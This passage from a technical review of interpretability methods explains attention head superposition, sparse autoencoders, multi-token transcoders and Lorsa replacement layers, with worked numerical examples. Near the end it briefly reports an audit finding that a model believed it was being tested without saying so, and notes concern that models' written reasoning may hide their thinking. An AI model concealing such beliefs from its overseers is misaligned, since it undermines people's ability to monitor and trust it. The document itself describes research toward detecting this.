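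This also helps to explain why, in the text about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory" to an unrelated word, "a". An earlier head had copied a Zambian feature to "a" from the name of a Zambian charity, and the strongest match was between that feature and an Ivory Coast feature. The attention nearly vanished when "Zambia" replaced "Ivory Coast", as expected if the head suppresses members of the same set.

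The fall from 0.87 to 0.08 for Zambia is 4.3 in log-odds, slightly more than the total from the twenty matches in the earlier example. But swapping in other African countries gives a median of 0.27, which is already a fall of 2.9, so only about 1.4 of the drop separates Zambia from a typical country. The other 2.9 depends on something that made "Ivory Coast" unusual in this text, which same-set suppression alone doesn't obviously explain. Luger and colleagues acknowledge that they understand only part of this head, and that many of its activations on ordinary text don't clearly fit the pattern.

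### What would count as a confirmed example

For all three heads, it is unclear whether a head is the right unit to study. Anthropic's researchers listed superposition across heads and the number of dimensions an attentional feature needs as separate open questions on the Transformer Circuits Thread in April 2025. The distinction matters for the answer-selection head, which could be hard to read because its feature is spread over other heads or because one genuine feature takes up many of the head's dimensions.

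Luger and colleagues had no confirmed example of attention superposition in a real large language model. They didn't accept toy models as a substitute, because it isn't clear that these reproduce anything that happens in real heads. They asked for two kinds of example. One is a behaviour that makes sense only across several heads, and the line-break heads don't qualify as that kind.

The other kind would be a feature hidden in the weak activations of many readable heads, much as earlier research found a feature for Hebrew text hidden among neurons. HeadVis isn't ideally suited to finding one, because its plots of queries, keys and outputs use the token pairs with the largest outputs, which would exclude those weak activations. HeadVis can also rank all heads by their attention between two chosen tokens, but this is better suited to the first kind, and the open-source release doesn't include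 it. Luger and colleagues also studied only one query and one key at a time, so they could have missed any behaviour that depends on competition among keys.

In June 2026, Neuronpedia (2026), a website for exploring the insides of models, used HeadVis to let people browse more than 36,000 attention heads from 37 models.

No later work appears to have given a confirmed example of attention head superposition. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, from about the same time as HeadVis, comes closest. It finds pieces of weight matrices that direct attention in several heads at once, but in a model with only 67 million parameters. It also uses "attention head superposition" only in the strict sense, and doesn't claim to have found it. Franco and colleagues discussed several heads computing one output in superposition, but they too cited a toy model, and left open whether similar coordination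 can be observed among the singular vectors of real heads.

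## What a feature dictionary keeps and discards

A signal that is faint in every attention head can still be strong in the layer's output, because the layer adds the heads' outputs together. A sparse autoencoder can be trained on this sum, so researchers don't have to guess in advance which heads belong together. How much of a distributed pattern it recovers depends on its cut-off and on which activations it is trained to reconstruct.

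### Encoder, decoder and cut-off

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, give a general form that covers the common designs. For an activation $x$, an encoder computes the strength of every feature in the dictionary:

$$f(x) = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

A decoder then rebuilds the activation from those strengths:

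$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the feature directions, and there are many more of them than $x$ has dimensions. Training adjusts the weights and biases to minimise

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + S(f(x))$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, $S$, penalizes the autoencoder for using many features at once. L0 is the average number of active features.

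Designs differ in $\sigma$ and $S$. Early dictionaries used ReLU with a penalty proportional to the features' total strength. JumpReLU leaves a value unchanged if it exceeds a learned threshold and otherwise sets it to zero, and its penalty is a fixed amount per active feature. TopK keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no penalty.

Penalising total strength has the side effect of removing weak signals and shrinking the rest. Suppose a feature's direction has length 1 and is at right angles to all the others, and the activation contains an amount $a$ of it. If the penalty is 0.4 times the feature's strength, the loss is lowest when the strength is $a - 0.2$, or zero if $a$ is less than 0.2. The table compares the three designs on an activation that contains four such features.

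| Amount in the activation | ReLU, penalty of 0.4 × strength | JumpReLU, threshold 0.2 | TopK, $k = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With TopK, the cut-off depends on what else is active, so the same weak signal can be kept in one text and dropped in another. The signal of 0.3, for example, would survive on a token where only one other feature was stronger.

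### Ten contributions of 0.1

Now suppose the penalty is 0.04 per active feature, and the directions are again at right angles with length 1. Activating a feature at strength $a$ removes $a^2$ from the squared error and adds 0.04 to the penalty, so it lowers the loss only if

$$a^2 > 0.04$$

The cut-off is therefore 0.2. If ten heads in the same layer each write 0.1 along the same direction, a dictionary trained on the layer's summed output receives a signal of 1.0. Representing that signal removes 1.0 from the squared error and adds a penalty of 0.04, so the dictionary keeps it as an active feature. Friedman and colleagues used a separate dictionary for each head. At this penalty, that design would lose the signal, because representing one head's share removes only 0.01 from the squared error.

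The signal is also lost if the ten heads are in ten different layers and each layer has its own dictionary. Each dictionary drops its head's contribution of 0.1, which gives a squared error of only 0.01. But the missing contributions all point in the same direction, so they add up. If a researcher replaces all ten outputs with their reconstructions, the model loses the full signal of 1.0, and the squared error is 100 times the error at any one layer.

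A dictionary trained on the residual stream can do better, because the writes accumulate there. If no later component deletes them, the signal reaches 0.3 after three of the ten layers and passes the cut-off. But the feature's strength doesn't show which layers contributed to it. A dictionary that spans two layers would still drop the signal in this example, because two errors of 0.01 add up to only 0.02, which is less than 0.04.

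For a single layer, there are four cases:

| | Total above the dictionary's cut-off | Total below the dictionary's cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| **Carried by one head** | An ordinary feature that comes from one head | No active feature; the signal becomes reconstruction error |
| **Spread over several heads** | An ordinary feature that comes from several heads | No active feature, and tests of single heads may miss the signal too |

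A dictionary trained on an attention layer's output can recover a pattern that a map of individual heads misses. But it can also drop a weak signal from a single head that an analyst could easily identify.

A feature that passes the cut-off may still be left out, because a dictionary has a limited number of features and training favours those that reduce the average loss most. A feature with a strength of 0.3 that is active on 1 per cent of tokens lowers the average loss by $0.01 \times (0.09 - 0.04) = 0.0005$. A feature with a strength of 1.0 that is active on one token in a million lowers it by about 0.000001. A small dictionary would learn the weaker, more common feature first.

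### Tracing a feature back to heads

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, showed how to find the heads behind a feature. They took the short vector that each head produces before $W_O$ expands it, and joined the vectors of all the heads in a layer end to end so that one feature could draw on several heads. They then trained a dictionary on the joined vectors.

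Each feature direction $d_i$ is then also a row of slices, one per head, and the length of a slice indicates how much of the feature that head writes. Head $k$'s share of feature $i$ is

$$h_{i,k} = \frac{\lVert d_{i,k} \rVert}{\sum_j \lVert d_{i,j} \rVert}$$

If ten heads contribute equally, each has a share of 10 per cent. These shares depend only on the dictionary's weights. For a particular text, Kissane and colleagues split the feature's strength into contributions from each head and each source token. Before the cut-off, and leaving out the biases, the strength at position $i$ is

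$$\sum_h \sum_{j \le i} A^h_{ij}\; w_h^\top W^h_V\, x_j$$

where $w_h$ is head $h$'s slice of the feature's encoder weights. This sum is exact for the attention pattern the model produced, but it doesn't explain why the heads attended where they did.

In a two-layer model, one feature indicated that "board" should come next because the text was repeating an earlier passage. A single induction head accounted for 94 per cent of the variation in the feature's strength. Another feature was active in questions beginning with "Which", and several heads contributed to it, mostly by moving information from the word "Which". When the word occurred twice, one of these heads attended mainly to the later occurrence and another about equally to both. The researchers couldn't tell whether this was attention superposition or a sum of slightly different features from different heads.

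Joining the heads' vectors also changes which signals pass the cut-off. Kissane and colleagues expected to find the same features as in the layer's final output, because that output is a linear transformation of the joined vector. But the transformation can change the size of a signal. Suppose $W_O$ maps three heads' slices, each of length 0.1, onto the same direction without changing their lengths. In the layer's output they add up to 0.3, so capturing the signal reduces the squared error by 0.09, which is enough to pass the cut-off. In the joined vector they occupy separate coordinates, so their squared lengths add up to only 0.03, and the dictionary drops them. With ten heads, the squared lengths add up to 0.1, and the signal passes in both places. Signals can also be lost in the layer's output. If two heads write 0.5 and −0.5 along one direction, they cancel there but remain well above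 the cut-off in the joined vector.

Both kinds of dictionary are now available for larger models. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) report in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* that the public Gemma Scope collection uses the joined vectors for attention layers, while Llama Scope uses the layers' final outputs.

### What the attention dictionaries found in GPT-2

Kissane and colleagues used their dictionaries to survey all 144 heads in GPT-2 small. For each head, they examined the ten features in which it had the largest share. All ten were closely related in only 14 heads, so they estimated that about 90 per cent of the heads perform at least two different tasks. They confirmed one case without using the dictionary, finding that removing head 10.2 damaged both digit copying and web address completion more than removing any other head in layer 10.

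This is evidence that heads have several jobs, but it is little evidence of how many heads share a job. Ranking features by a head's share favours the ones other heads contribute least to. A feature divided equally among ten heads would rank low for all of them.

The dictionaries also helped distinguish two induction heads that had looked redundant. The features of head 5.1 suggested that it needs at least two matching tokens in a row, while head 5.5 needs only one. Tests on repeated random tokens supported this. Head 5.1's induction score rose from below 0.3 with short matches to above 0.7 with longer ones. *What Survives the Reset* uses 0.3 as its cut-off for labelling induction heads.

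Earlier maps of the attention heads involved in indirect object identification had shown that induction heads passed on some information about the position of the repeated name, but not what that information was. Three dictionary features in layer 5 suggested that the heads passed on whether the name had first appeared before or after "and". Kissane and colleagues tested this by replacing the outputs of layers 5 and 6 at the repeated name with outputs from altered prompts. When the altered prompts had different names and extra filler text but kept the same order around "and", the correct name kept 93 per cent of its lead over the other name. When the only change was from "and" to "alongside", it kept 43 per cent.

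### The Hebrew feature

The best-known example of a clear feature hidden in weak activations is one that responds to Hebrew text in a one-layer transformer. *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) found it by decomposing the activations of the model's 512 MLP neurons into more than 4,000 features. No single neuron corresponds to it, because the signal is spread over the weak activations of many neurons that respond more strongly to other things.

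Hebrew was a convenient test because its letters have their own range of character codes, so the researchers could calculate how likely each token was to be Hebrew and compare that with how strongly the feature activated. They also looked for a matching feature in a second transformer, trained from different random weights, to check that the feature wasn't specific to one model.

A dictionary can detect such a feature even when it is hard to see in any single neuron. Suppose Hebrew text changes each of 100 neurons by 0.1. If a neuron's other uses push it as high as 5, its strongest activations will show no sign of Hebrew. But together the 100 changes form a vector of length 1, well above a cut-off of 0.2. Luger and colleagues hoped to find something similar in attention heads. The "Which" feature isn't a clear example, because the main heads behind it visibly attend to "Which".

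Even a clean feature is less reliable when it is only slightly active. The same model has a feature for Arabic script, which makes up 0.13 per cent of the training tokens. Arabic accounts for 98 per cent of the tokens on which the feature's strength exceeds 5, but only 25 per cent of those on which it is barely active. Lowering a dictionary's cut-off to catch weaker signals may therefore let in more false ones.

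How often neurons hide features in this way is in dispute. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, by Cammarata, argues that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition, and that better tools make most neurons in modern models understandable. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that roughly 90 per cent of neurons' positive and negative responses had one main function. But that figure depends partly on how much weight the analyst gives weak activations, which is where the Hebrew signal was. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) likewise found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of sampled cases. Both studies are about MLP neurons, so neither settles the question for attention heads.

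### What the reconstruction leaves out

Researchers often judge a dictionary by replacing the model's activation with the reconstruction and measuring how much worse the model predicts the next token. A common score is

$$\text{loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{L_{\text{dictionary}} - L_{\text{original}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

where $L_{\text{zero}}$ is the loss when the activation is replaced by zeros. In GPT-2 small, the attention dictionaries of Kissane and colleagues recovered between 76 and 99 per cent, usually with 20 or fewer active features.

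The percentage depends heavily on how much zeroing raises the loss. Suppose the original loss is 3.0. If zeroing the residual stream raises it to 10.0 and the dictionary raises it to 3.35, the score is 95 per cent. If zeroing one attention layer raises it only to 3.2 and that layer's dictionary raises it to 3.04, the score is 80 per cent, although this dictionary adds only 0.04 to the loss, compared with 0.35 for the first.

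Extrapolating from scaling curves, Bushnaq (2024) estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that inserting just one of the best dictionaries of the time into the residual stream usually made a model's predictions only as good as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. Neel Nanda replied that such conversions are hard to get right, but a high percentage of recovered loss can still conceal a large drop in quality.

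Engels and colleagues studied the error in dictionaries for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. They found that a linear function of the original activation could predict about half of the error vector, although the figure ranged from 15 to 72 per cent across dictionaries. The size of the error was even more predictable. Large dictionaries also tended to have high error on the same tokens as small ones.

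The unpredictable half, called nonlinear error, can include information that the model encodes linearly. Consider a weak signal along one direction. If the dictionary has no feature for that direction, it always loses the whole signal, and the error is a linear function of the activation. If it has a feature with a cut-off of 0.2, the error equals the signal below 0.2 and is zero above it, which is not a linear function. A weak signal from several heads could therefore end up in either half.

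In the middle layers, larger dictionaries with the same number of active features (L0) had less linear error but about the same amount of nonlinear error. This suggests that adding features mainly recovers directions that smaller dictionaries lack. Allowing more features to be active at once did reduce the nonlinear error. New autoencoders trained on the nonlinear error reconstructed it poorly and produced less interpretable features, which suggests that it contains fewer undiscovered features. Both kinds of error harmed the model's predictions in proportion to their size.

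None of this shows how much of the error consists of weak signals from attention heads, because the error includes everything the dictionary failed to reproduce, including mistakes in the strengths of features it already has.

### Dead features in attention dictionaries

Attention outputs pose a further problem. Many features in their dictionaries are dead, which Wang and colleagues define as never activating over 10 million tokens. They connect this with how few directions the outputs mainly occupy. To count those directions, they take the singular values $\sigma_k$ of a large collection of activations, divide each by their total to get $p_k$, and calculate the effective rank:

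$$\exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k\Big)$$

Effective rank is higher when singular values are more equal, so two equal values give an effective rank of 2, while two in the ratio 9 to 1 give about 1.4. Across several model families, the effective rank was about 60 per cent of the number of dimensions for attention outputs and about 90 per cent for MLP outputs and the residual stream. In a middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the strongest 39.1 per cent of the directions in the attention output recovered over 99 per cent of the loss.

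Random starting directions for features often point partly outside this subspace. Wang and colleagues started the features inside it and used an optimiser suited to sparse updates. In a dictionary of a million features, these changes reduced the share of dead features from 87 per cent to below 1 per cent. The improvement makes it plausible that the low rank causes dead features, though they acknowledge that they haven't established how.

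Reviving dead features gives a dictionary more room for rare signals, but starting from the strongest directions could make it harder to capture a faint signal that lies elsewhere. Wang and colleagues checked and report that the new dictionaries still covered the weaker directions. They also suggest that attention superposition makes the heads' outputs overlap, which would lower the rank. The overlap by itself isn't evidence of superposition, because heads with unrelated functions can also write along the same directions.

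### Are combinations missing?

Another explanation of the error is that models store information about combinations of features that no sum of individual features can express. Claflin (2026), in *Feature Integration Spaces*, tested this on one layer of OpenLLaMA-3B by training a second network to predict a dictionary's error from its features. This network had a linear part and a part built from products such as $f_i f_j$, which are nonzero only when both features are active.

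The second network reduced the error by 23.4 per cent. The linear part contributed 95.5 per cent of this improvement and the products only 4.5 per cent. A dictionary's decoder is already linear, so the linear part's large share suggests that the decoder wasn't the best possible linear fit, or that the correction used features the decoder had left out. Training the dictionary and the second network together raised the improvement to 41.3 per cent. But when Claflin measured the mismatch between the model's output probabilities and the originals, the linear part alone reduced it by 50.9 per cent, and adding the products raised this reduction only to 51.9 per cent.

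Claflin also changed the strength of one combination feature and found that its effect on formal and emotional words wasn't simply additive ($p = 0.027$). Of the 7,500 combination features, this one's activity had differed most clearly between the types of test sentence. The result is compatible with some nonlinear encoding, but the experiments give much stronger support for improving the linear part of dictionaries.

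A dictionary can also preserve a combination without having a feature for it. In the parity example, the two heads' outputs add up to 1 for "odd" and to 0 or 2 for "even", and a dictionary can reproduce these totals perfectly with one feature. Because that feature is active when the total is either 1 or 2, an analyst who recorded only whether it was active could not reliably tell "odd" from "even", but one who recorded how strongly it was active could.

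### Distributed patterns and features compared

A distributed pattern may correspond to one feature, several features or none, because the term describes how heads supply a signal, not how an analyst has divided an activation into features.

| | Distributed pattern | Dictionary feature |
|---|---|---|
| **Object** | A signal in the outputs of several heads | A learned direction with a strength on each token |
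| **Strength** | Each head's share may be weak, and the total may be weak or strong | Zero unless it passes the cut-off |
| **Sparsity** | Can occur on few tokens or many | Active on few tokens, alongside few other features |
| **Sufficient alone?** | No single head carries the whole signal | One feature can represent the whole signal, but may not |
| **Link to heads** | Part of the definition | Unknown until someone traces it; may be one head or many |

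The last row matters when researchers use features to study heads. A list of active features can show that a layer has written something about Hebrew or a repeated name, but not whether one head wrote it or ten did. Even after tracing a feature to ten heads, a researcher must ablate heads in groups to find out whether the model needs all ten.

### How far researchers rely on these tools

Dictionaries are still among the main tools of interpretability. Shone and Dunlap wrote in November 2026 that most current tools use learned features, directions in the residual stream, or separate models that describe activations in words. But two leading teams have given up full decomposition as their main goal. One of them, Google DeepMind's team, said in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025 that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems directly useful for AI safety.

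Anthropic's team has made a similar change and now prioritises work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Its reasons include the need to investigate misbehaviour in current models and the concern that models' written reasoning will reveal less of their thinking. According to Lindsey, this concern makes it more urgent to improve and deploy monitoring methods that inspect a model's activations directly.

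Some newer tools describe an activation in ordinary language. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues trained one model to turn an activation into text and another to rebuild the activation from that text (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026). Anthropic used this method in its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. The method describes the residual stream as a whole, so it doesn't show which heads supplied the information.

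## Replacement layers that learn units spanning several heads

A dictionary trained on an attention layer's output can capture in one feature what several heads write, but it doesn't model how the heads moved that information between tokens. A replacement layer models that movement. It receives the original layer's input and learns to produce the same output with many simple units, only a few of which are active on any token. Each unit moves information from earlier tokens, as a head does, but it needn't match any of the original heads, so a single unit can perform a function that was spread across several of them.

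Researchers first used this approach to replace MLP layers with transcoders, which are like sparse autoencoders except that they predict a layer's output from its input. Attention is harder to replace because the output at one token also depends on earlier tokens. Mathwin and colleagues' gated attention blocks could replace attention in toy models that had three to five rules, but a layer of a language model may need many thousands of units.

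### A wide attention layer that trained badly

Jermyn and colleagues began with the most direct version, an attention layer with many more heads than the original. They wanted each new head to perform one behaviour, so they penalised complicated heads. The penalty they settled on was

$$\big(\lVert W_{QK}\rVert_*\, \lVert W_{OV}\rVert_*\big)^{\beta}, \qquad \tfrac{1}{2} < \beta < 1$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_*$ is the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values.

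A small example shows why $\beta$ has to lie in this range. Suppose two unrelated skip-trigrams each need one singular value of 1 in the QK circuit and one in the OV circuit. Two separate heads have a total penalty of 2. A single head that handles both has a nuclear norm of 2 in each circuit, so its penalty is $4^\beta$. This is more than 2 if $\beta$ is above 1/2, so minimizing the penalty puts the two skip-trigrams in separate heads.

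An induction head should stay whole, though. Suppose its QK circuit uses ten matches and its OV circuit copies ten directions. Keeping it as one head gives a penalty of $100^\beta$. Splitting it into ten heads, each with all ten matches but only one output direction, gives a total penalty of $10 \times 10^\beta$, which is higher whenever $\beta$ is below 1. With $\beta = 0.75$, the penalty is about 32 for the single head and 56 for the ten heads.

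Training only partly achieved this. Some heads implemented particular skip-trigrams and others appeared to perform induction, but the results were always messy. Jermyn and colleagues thought a poorly optimised training setup was the most likely cause. The layer was hard to scale to many heads, and they had no clear measure for comparing its many possible settings. They still believed the approach could probably work, but turned to simpler experiments that each addressed part of the problem.

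### Multi-token transcoders

One of these experiments borrowed the original heads' attention patterns instead of learning new ones. In a multi-token transcoder, an encoder at each source token $j$ computes the strength $f_k(x_j)$ of every feature $k$. The feature then moves to later tokens through its own mix of the original heads' patterns, and a decoder writes it along a direction $d_k$. Leaving out biases, the output at position $i$ is

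$$\hat{y}_i = \sum_k d_k \sum_{j \le i} \Big(\ell_{k0}\, I_{ij} + \sum_h \ell_{kh}\, A^h_{ij}\Big) f_k(x_j)$$

The feature's loading on head $h$, $\ell_{kh}$, can be positive or negative and is the same for every text. The term $I_{ij}$ is 1 when $i = j$ and 0 otherwise, so a feature can stay at its own token. For example, suppose a feature has a loading of 0.5 on each of two heads and a strength of 2 at a source token. If the heads give that token attention weights of 0.6 and 0.2, the feature arrives with a strength of $2 \times (0.3 + 0.1) = 0.8$.

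Jermyn and colleagues trained transcoders with 100,000 features on single layers of an 18-layer transformer. Many features had clear attention patterns. One attended to surprising items, such as the occasional 2 in a long list of 1s. Induction features relied mainly on heads already known to perform induction.

To test whether features needed several heads, the team trained another version in which each feature could use only one head. At equal error, this version usually had two to four times as many active features (L0). Its features also attended much more often between tokens that seemed unrelated.

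A single-head transcoder can exactly reproduce a feature that uses three heads by splitting it into three features with the same encoder, one for each head. This triples L0 without changing the error. The two- to fourfold gap in L0 is therefore roughly what one would expect if the typical active feature drew substantially on two to four heads.

Jermyn and colleagues treated the result as moderate evidence for attention superposition. Strictly, superposition also requires more attentional features than heads. The transcoder's 100,000 features don't establish that, because many had nearly identical loadings and may be parts of one behaviour that moves many kinds of information. When the researchers grouped features by their loadings, the group sizes followed a smooth power law with no natural division between narrow and broad behaviours, which makes it hard to say how many behaviours there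 are.

A multi-token transcoder also can't explain why heads attend where they do, because it takes their attention patterns as given. The team tried to explain these patterns with paired query and key features that could contribute to the attention scores of several heads in a layer. Nearly all of the contribution came from only around a thousand induction features. When features could either raise or lower scores, the others tended to cancel out, with half raising scores and half lowering them. A learned unit can therefore span several heads while contributing almost nothing to their scores.

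### Features shared between layers

The same team looked for attention features spread over more than one layer. They trained one sparse autoencoder on the heads' value vectors from layer 4 of an 18-layer model, another on those from layer 10, and a third on both sets joined. For a fair comparison, they added the L0 of the two single-layer autoencoders and combined their errors. At equal error, the joint autoencoder needed about half as many active features as the other two combined.

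If every active feature in layer 4 had a partner in layer 10, merging each pair would halve L0, so the saving suggests a lot of overlap. Jermyn and colleagues called it significant evidence of attention representations that cross layers. However, both layers read from the residual stream, so a feature that persists to layer 10 can appear in both sets of value vectors even if the two layers use it for different purposes. The team also chose these layers because they contained the clearest induction heads, so other pairs of layers might overlap less.

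### Low-Rank Sparse Attention

He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, returned to the idea of a wide attention layer, with much tighter limits on its units. In their design, Low-Rank Sparse Attention or Lorsa, each unit has a one-dimensional OV circuit. It reads a single number from each source token, averages these numbers using its attention pattern, and writes the result along one direction. If $w_v^u$ is the direction unit $u$ reads and $w_o^u$ the direction it writes, then

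$$z^u_i = \sum_{j \le i} A^u_{ij}\,(w^u_v \cdot x_j), \qquad \hat{y}_i = \sum_{u \in \text{top } K} z^u_i\, w^u_o$$

Only the $K$ units with the largest activations $z^u_i$ contribute at each token. Groups of units share a QK circuit, which keeps the number of parameters manageable.

| Per layer | Pythia-160M | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original heads | 12 | 32 |
| Lorsa units | about 6,000 | about 32,000 |
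| Separate QK circuits in Lorsa | 96 | 256 |
| Lorsa units active per token | 64 | 128 |
| Parameters, original | 2.25 million | 64 million |
| Parameters, Lorsa | 18 million | 512 million |

Lorsa's QK circuits are as wide as those of the original heads, because narrower ones sharply reduced performance. Performance also dropped when Lorsa had fewer separate QK circuits than the original layer had heads.

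One unit in Pythia-160M performs induction only for the word "you", for example after a repeated "thank". Its output comes almost equally from heads 5.0 and 5.7, but the two heads differ greatly in their overall contributions to induction. He et al. measured these contributions by path patching, a version of activation patching that limits which routes an effect can take, and found scores of 4.00 for head 5.0 and 0.62 for head 5.7. An analyst who kept only heads scoring above 1 would discard the source of about half the "you" unit's output. Both heads perform induction, though, so the behaviour can be understood without viewing them together.

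To measure how widely the units were spread, He and colleagues expressed each original head's output as a combination of the Lorsa units' outputs and averaged each head's contribution to each unit over more than a million tokens. They then counted the fewest heads that together supplied more than 90 per cent of each unit. In Pythia-160M, about half the units needed one head, a quarter needed two, and a quarter needed three or more. He and colleagues state in the main text that about 25 per cent of units are spread across multiple heads, which matches the share that needed at least three, but about half needed at least two. The 90 per cent rule is another threshold chosen by the analyst, so a different percentage would change these shares.

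A further experiment suggests that new attention patterns account for only a small part of Lorsa's accuracy. When the researchers fixed its QK circuits to those of the original heads, so that each unit had to attend as one head did, Lorsa left 12.4 per cent of the variance in the layer's output unexplained, compared with 11.3 per cent when the QK circuits were learned freely. This result is compatible with the larger gap between the multi-token transcoders because the two tests measure different things. Lorsa's test compared errors at a fixed number of active units, and closing even a small gap in error can require many more active units.

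### What Lorsa's units look like

Lorsa's units were about as easy to interpret as the features of an ordinary dictionary trained on the attention layer's output. In a test by He and colleagues, GPT-4o wrote an explanation of each unit or feature from texts where it was strongly active, then used the explanation to predict how the unit or feature would behave on other texts. In 24 comparisons across the layers of Pythia-160M, Lorsa scored significantly higher in 6 and lower in 3, and the other 15 were ties. At the 5 per cent significance level used, about one of the 24 would differ by chance even if the methods were equally good. The test also used only strong activations and randomly chosen texts, so it is a poor check of whether the explanations hold for weak activations.

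Units with one-dimensional outputs split up behaviours that need many dimensions. One ordinary induction head can copy a wide range of tokens, but Lorsa has separate induction units for "you", "ve", last names, abbreviations and text in Italian. The number of units is therefore a poor measure of how many behaviours share the heads. The 12 heads in the original layer of Pythia-160M already have 768 output dimensions in total, 64 per head.

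Top-K selection also reintroduces a cut-off. Suppose ten heads each write 0.1 along one direction after attending to the same token. A single unit can represent the total with an activation of 1.0, which could well be among the 64 largest. But if the heads attend to ten different tokens for unrelated reasons, a single attention pattern may not match them all. Lorsa might then need ten units with activations of 0.1, and all ten could fall below the cut-off.

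Some signals are still spread across several units after the replacement. For the prompt "36+62=" in Llama-3.1-8B, three units move information about the first number to the end of the prompt. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and another to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 fits all three, so the units identify it together but not individually. Three more units identify 62 in the same way.

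Another practical problem with Lorsa was that most of its units were inactive. Wang and colleagues sharply reduced the number of inactive units, and improved the reconstruction, by starting each group of units from the weights of one original head and the directions it mainly uses. OpenMOSS's *Low-Rank Sparse Attention (Lorsa)*, a guide from the Fudan University team behind the method, now strongly recommends this. It could affect any measurement of spread across heads, because each unit starts out tied to one head. In He and colleagues' tests, starting the QK circuits from the original weights gave a reconstruction error of 11.2 per cent, almost the same as the 11.3 per cent from random weights, so the error gives little reason to prefer one set of units over the other.

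### Later versions

Lorsa handles one layer at a time, so it can't combine parts of a signal that come from different layers. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, found what seems to be such a signal in Leela Chess Zero. They replaced the model's attention layers with Lorsa and its MLP layers with transcoders. In one position, White could give checkmate by moving the queen to h7, where a bishop on d3 would protect it. Three similar units, in layers 1, 7 and 8, carried information about the bishop from d3 to h7.

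Removing any one of the three had little effect on the move. Blocking the flow of information from d3 to h7 in all three lowered the probability of the checkmating move from 28.75 to 23.35 per cent. Reversing the units' signals instead of removing them lowered it to 0.7 per cent, but this stronger intervention probably overstates how much the move depends on them. Lin and colleagues describe the pattern as cross-layer superposition, though the evidence supports the weaker claim that several layers carry similar information.

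The same approach now works on language models. OpenMOSS has combined Lorsa with transcoders into what it calls Complete Replacement Models, and Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* lets users trace circuits in one for Qwen3-1.7B, an open Alibaba model. For each Lorsa unit, the site lists the query and key features that contributed most to its attention. Neuronpedia's *Qwen3-1.7B* page dates the release of these units to April 2026. The conference version of the Lorsa paper (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also describes "subtoken" induction units, which match characters instead of whole tokens.

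Whether a replacement layer's units span heads depends partly on what its designers allow, and some have deliberately ruled out such units. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) uses a transcoder with a separate encoder for each head of CLIP, a model that connects images with text, so every unit reads from exactly one head.

### Does a good substitute work the same way?

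Units that span heads can describe a layer more compactly than units tied to one head, but this doesn't show that the model computes with them. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, explains why this distinction matters more for a transcoder than for a sparse autoencoder. An autoencoder only describes what an activation contains, but a transcoder is supposed to show how a layer computed it, and very different computations can produce the same result.

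Olah's example starts with a network that replaces each number in a list with its absolute value, using two neurons per number:

$$|x| = \text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x)$$

A transcoder trained on random sparse inputs learned almost exactly these neurons. Olah then made 5 per cent of the inputs identical, with 1 in the first three places and 0 everywhere else. The transcoder now learned an extra feature that detected this input and produced the whole answer at once, although nothing in the original network detects it. Such a feature could compute $\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - 2)$, which is 1 on the repeated input and 0 whenever at most two of the three numbers are nonzero, since none of them exceeds 1. The transcoder then needs only one active feature for each repetition, instead of the three the original method needs.

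Olah's possible remedy uses the Jacobian, the matrix showing how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. On the repeated input, each of the network's outputs depends only on the corresponding input, whereas the memorised feature makes each of the first three outputs depend on all three inputs. Penalising the difference between the two Jacobians during training removed the memorised feature, although it left some other features slightly distorted. Olah doesn't expect a perfect match to be desirable in real models, because superposition probably blurs their Jacobians. He presents all of this as preliminary.

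The example contains no attention, but a sparsity penalty can create a similar problem with heads. Suppose two heads do separate jobs and write in orthogonal directions, but their jobs nearly always occur together and involve the same source token. A replacement layer can then use one fewer active unit by merging the two jobs into a single unit. If the heads give the source token attention weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the correct outputs are 0.6 in one direction and 0.4 in the other. A merged unit that uses only the first head's pattern writes 0.6 in both directions, with a squared error of 0.04. A merged unit that averages the two patterns writes 0.5 in both, with a squared error of 0.02, so the more accurate unit spans two heads even though they do separate jobs. Texts in which only one of the jobs occurs would expose the mistake, because the merged unit would write both signals or neither.

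Olah points out that a transcoder for a single layer can't depart very far from the model's computation, because it has to match the model's state after every layer. Units that cover several layers have more freedom to depart from it. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this in a toy model that computes logical functions in a known way. A cross-layer transcoder could replace a chain of several steps with a sum of single steps that gave the same results. The two-layer value dictionary calls for similar caution, because one of its features might stand for two successive steps.

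### Models trained to be sparse

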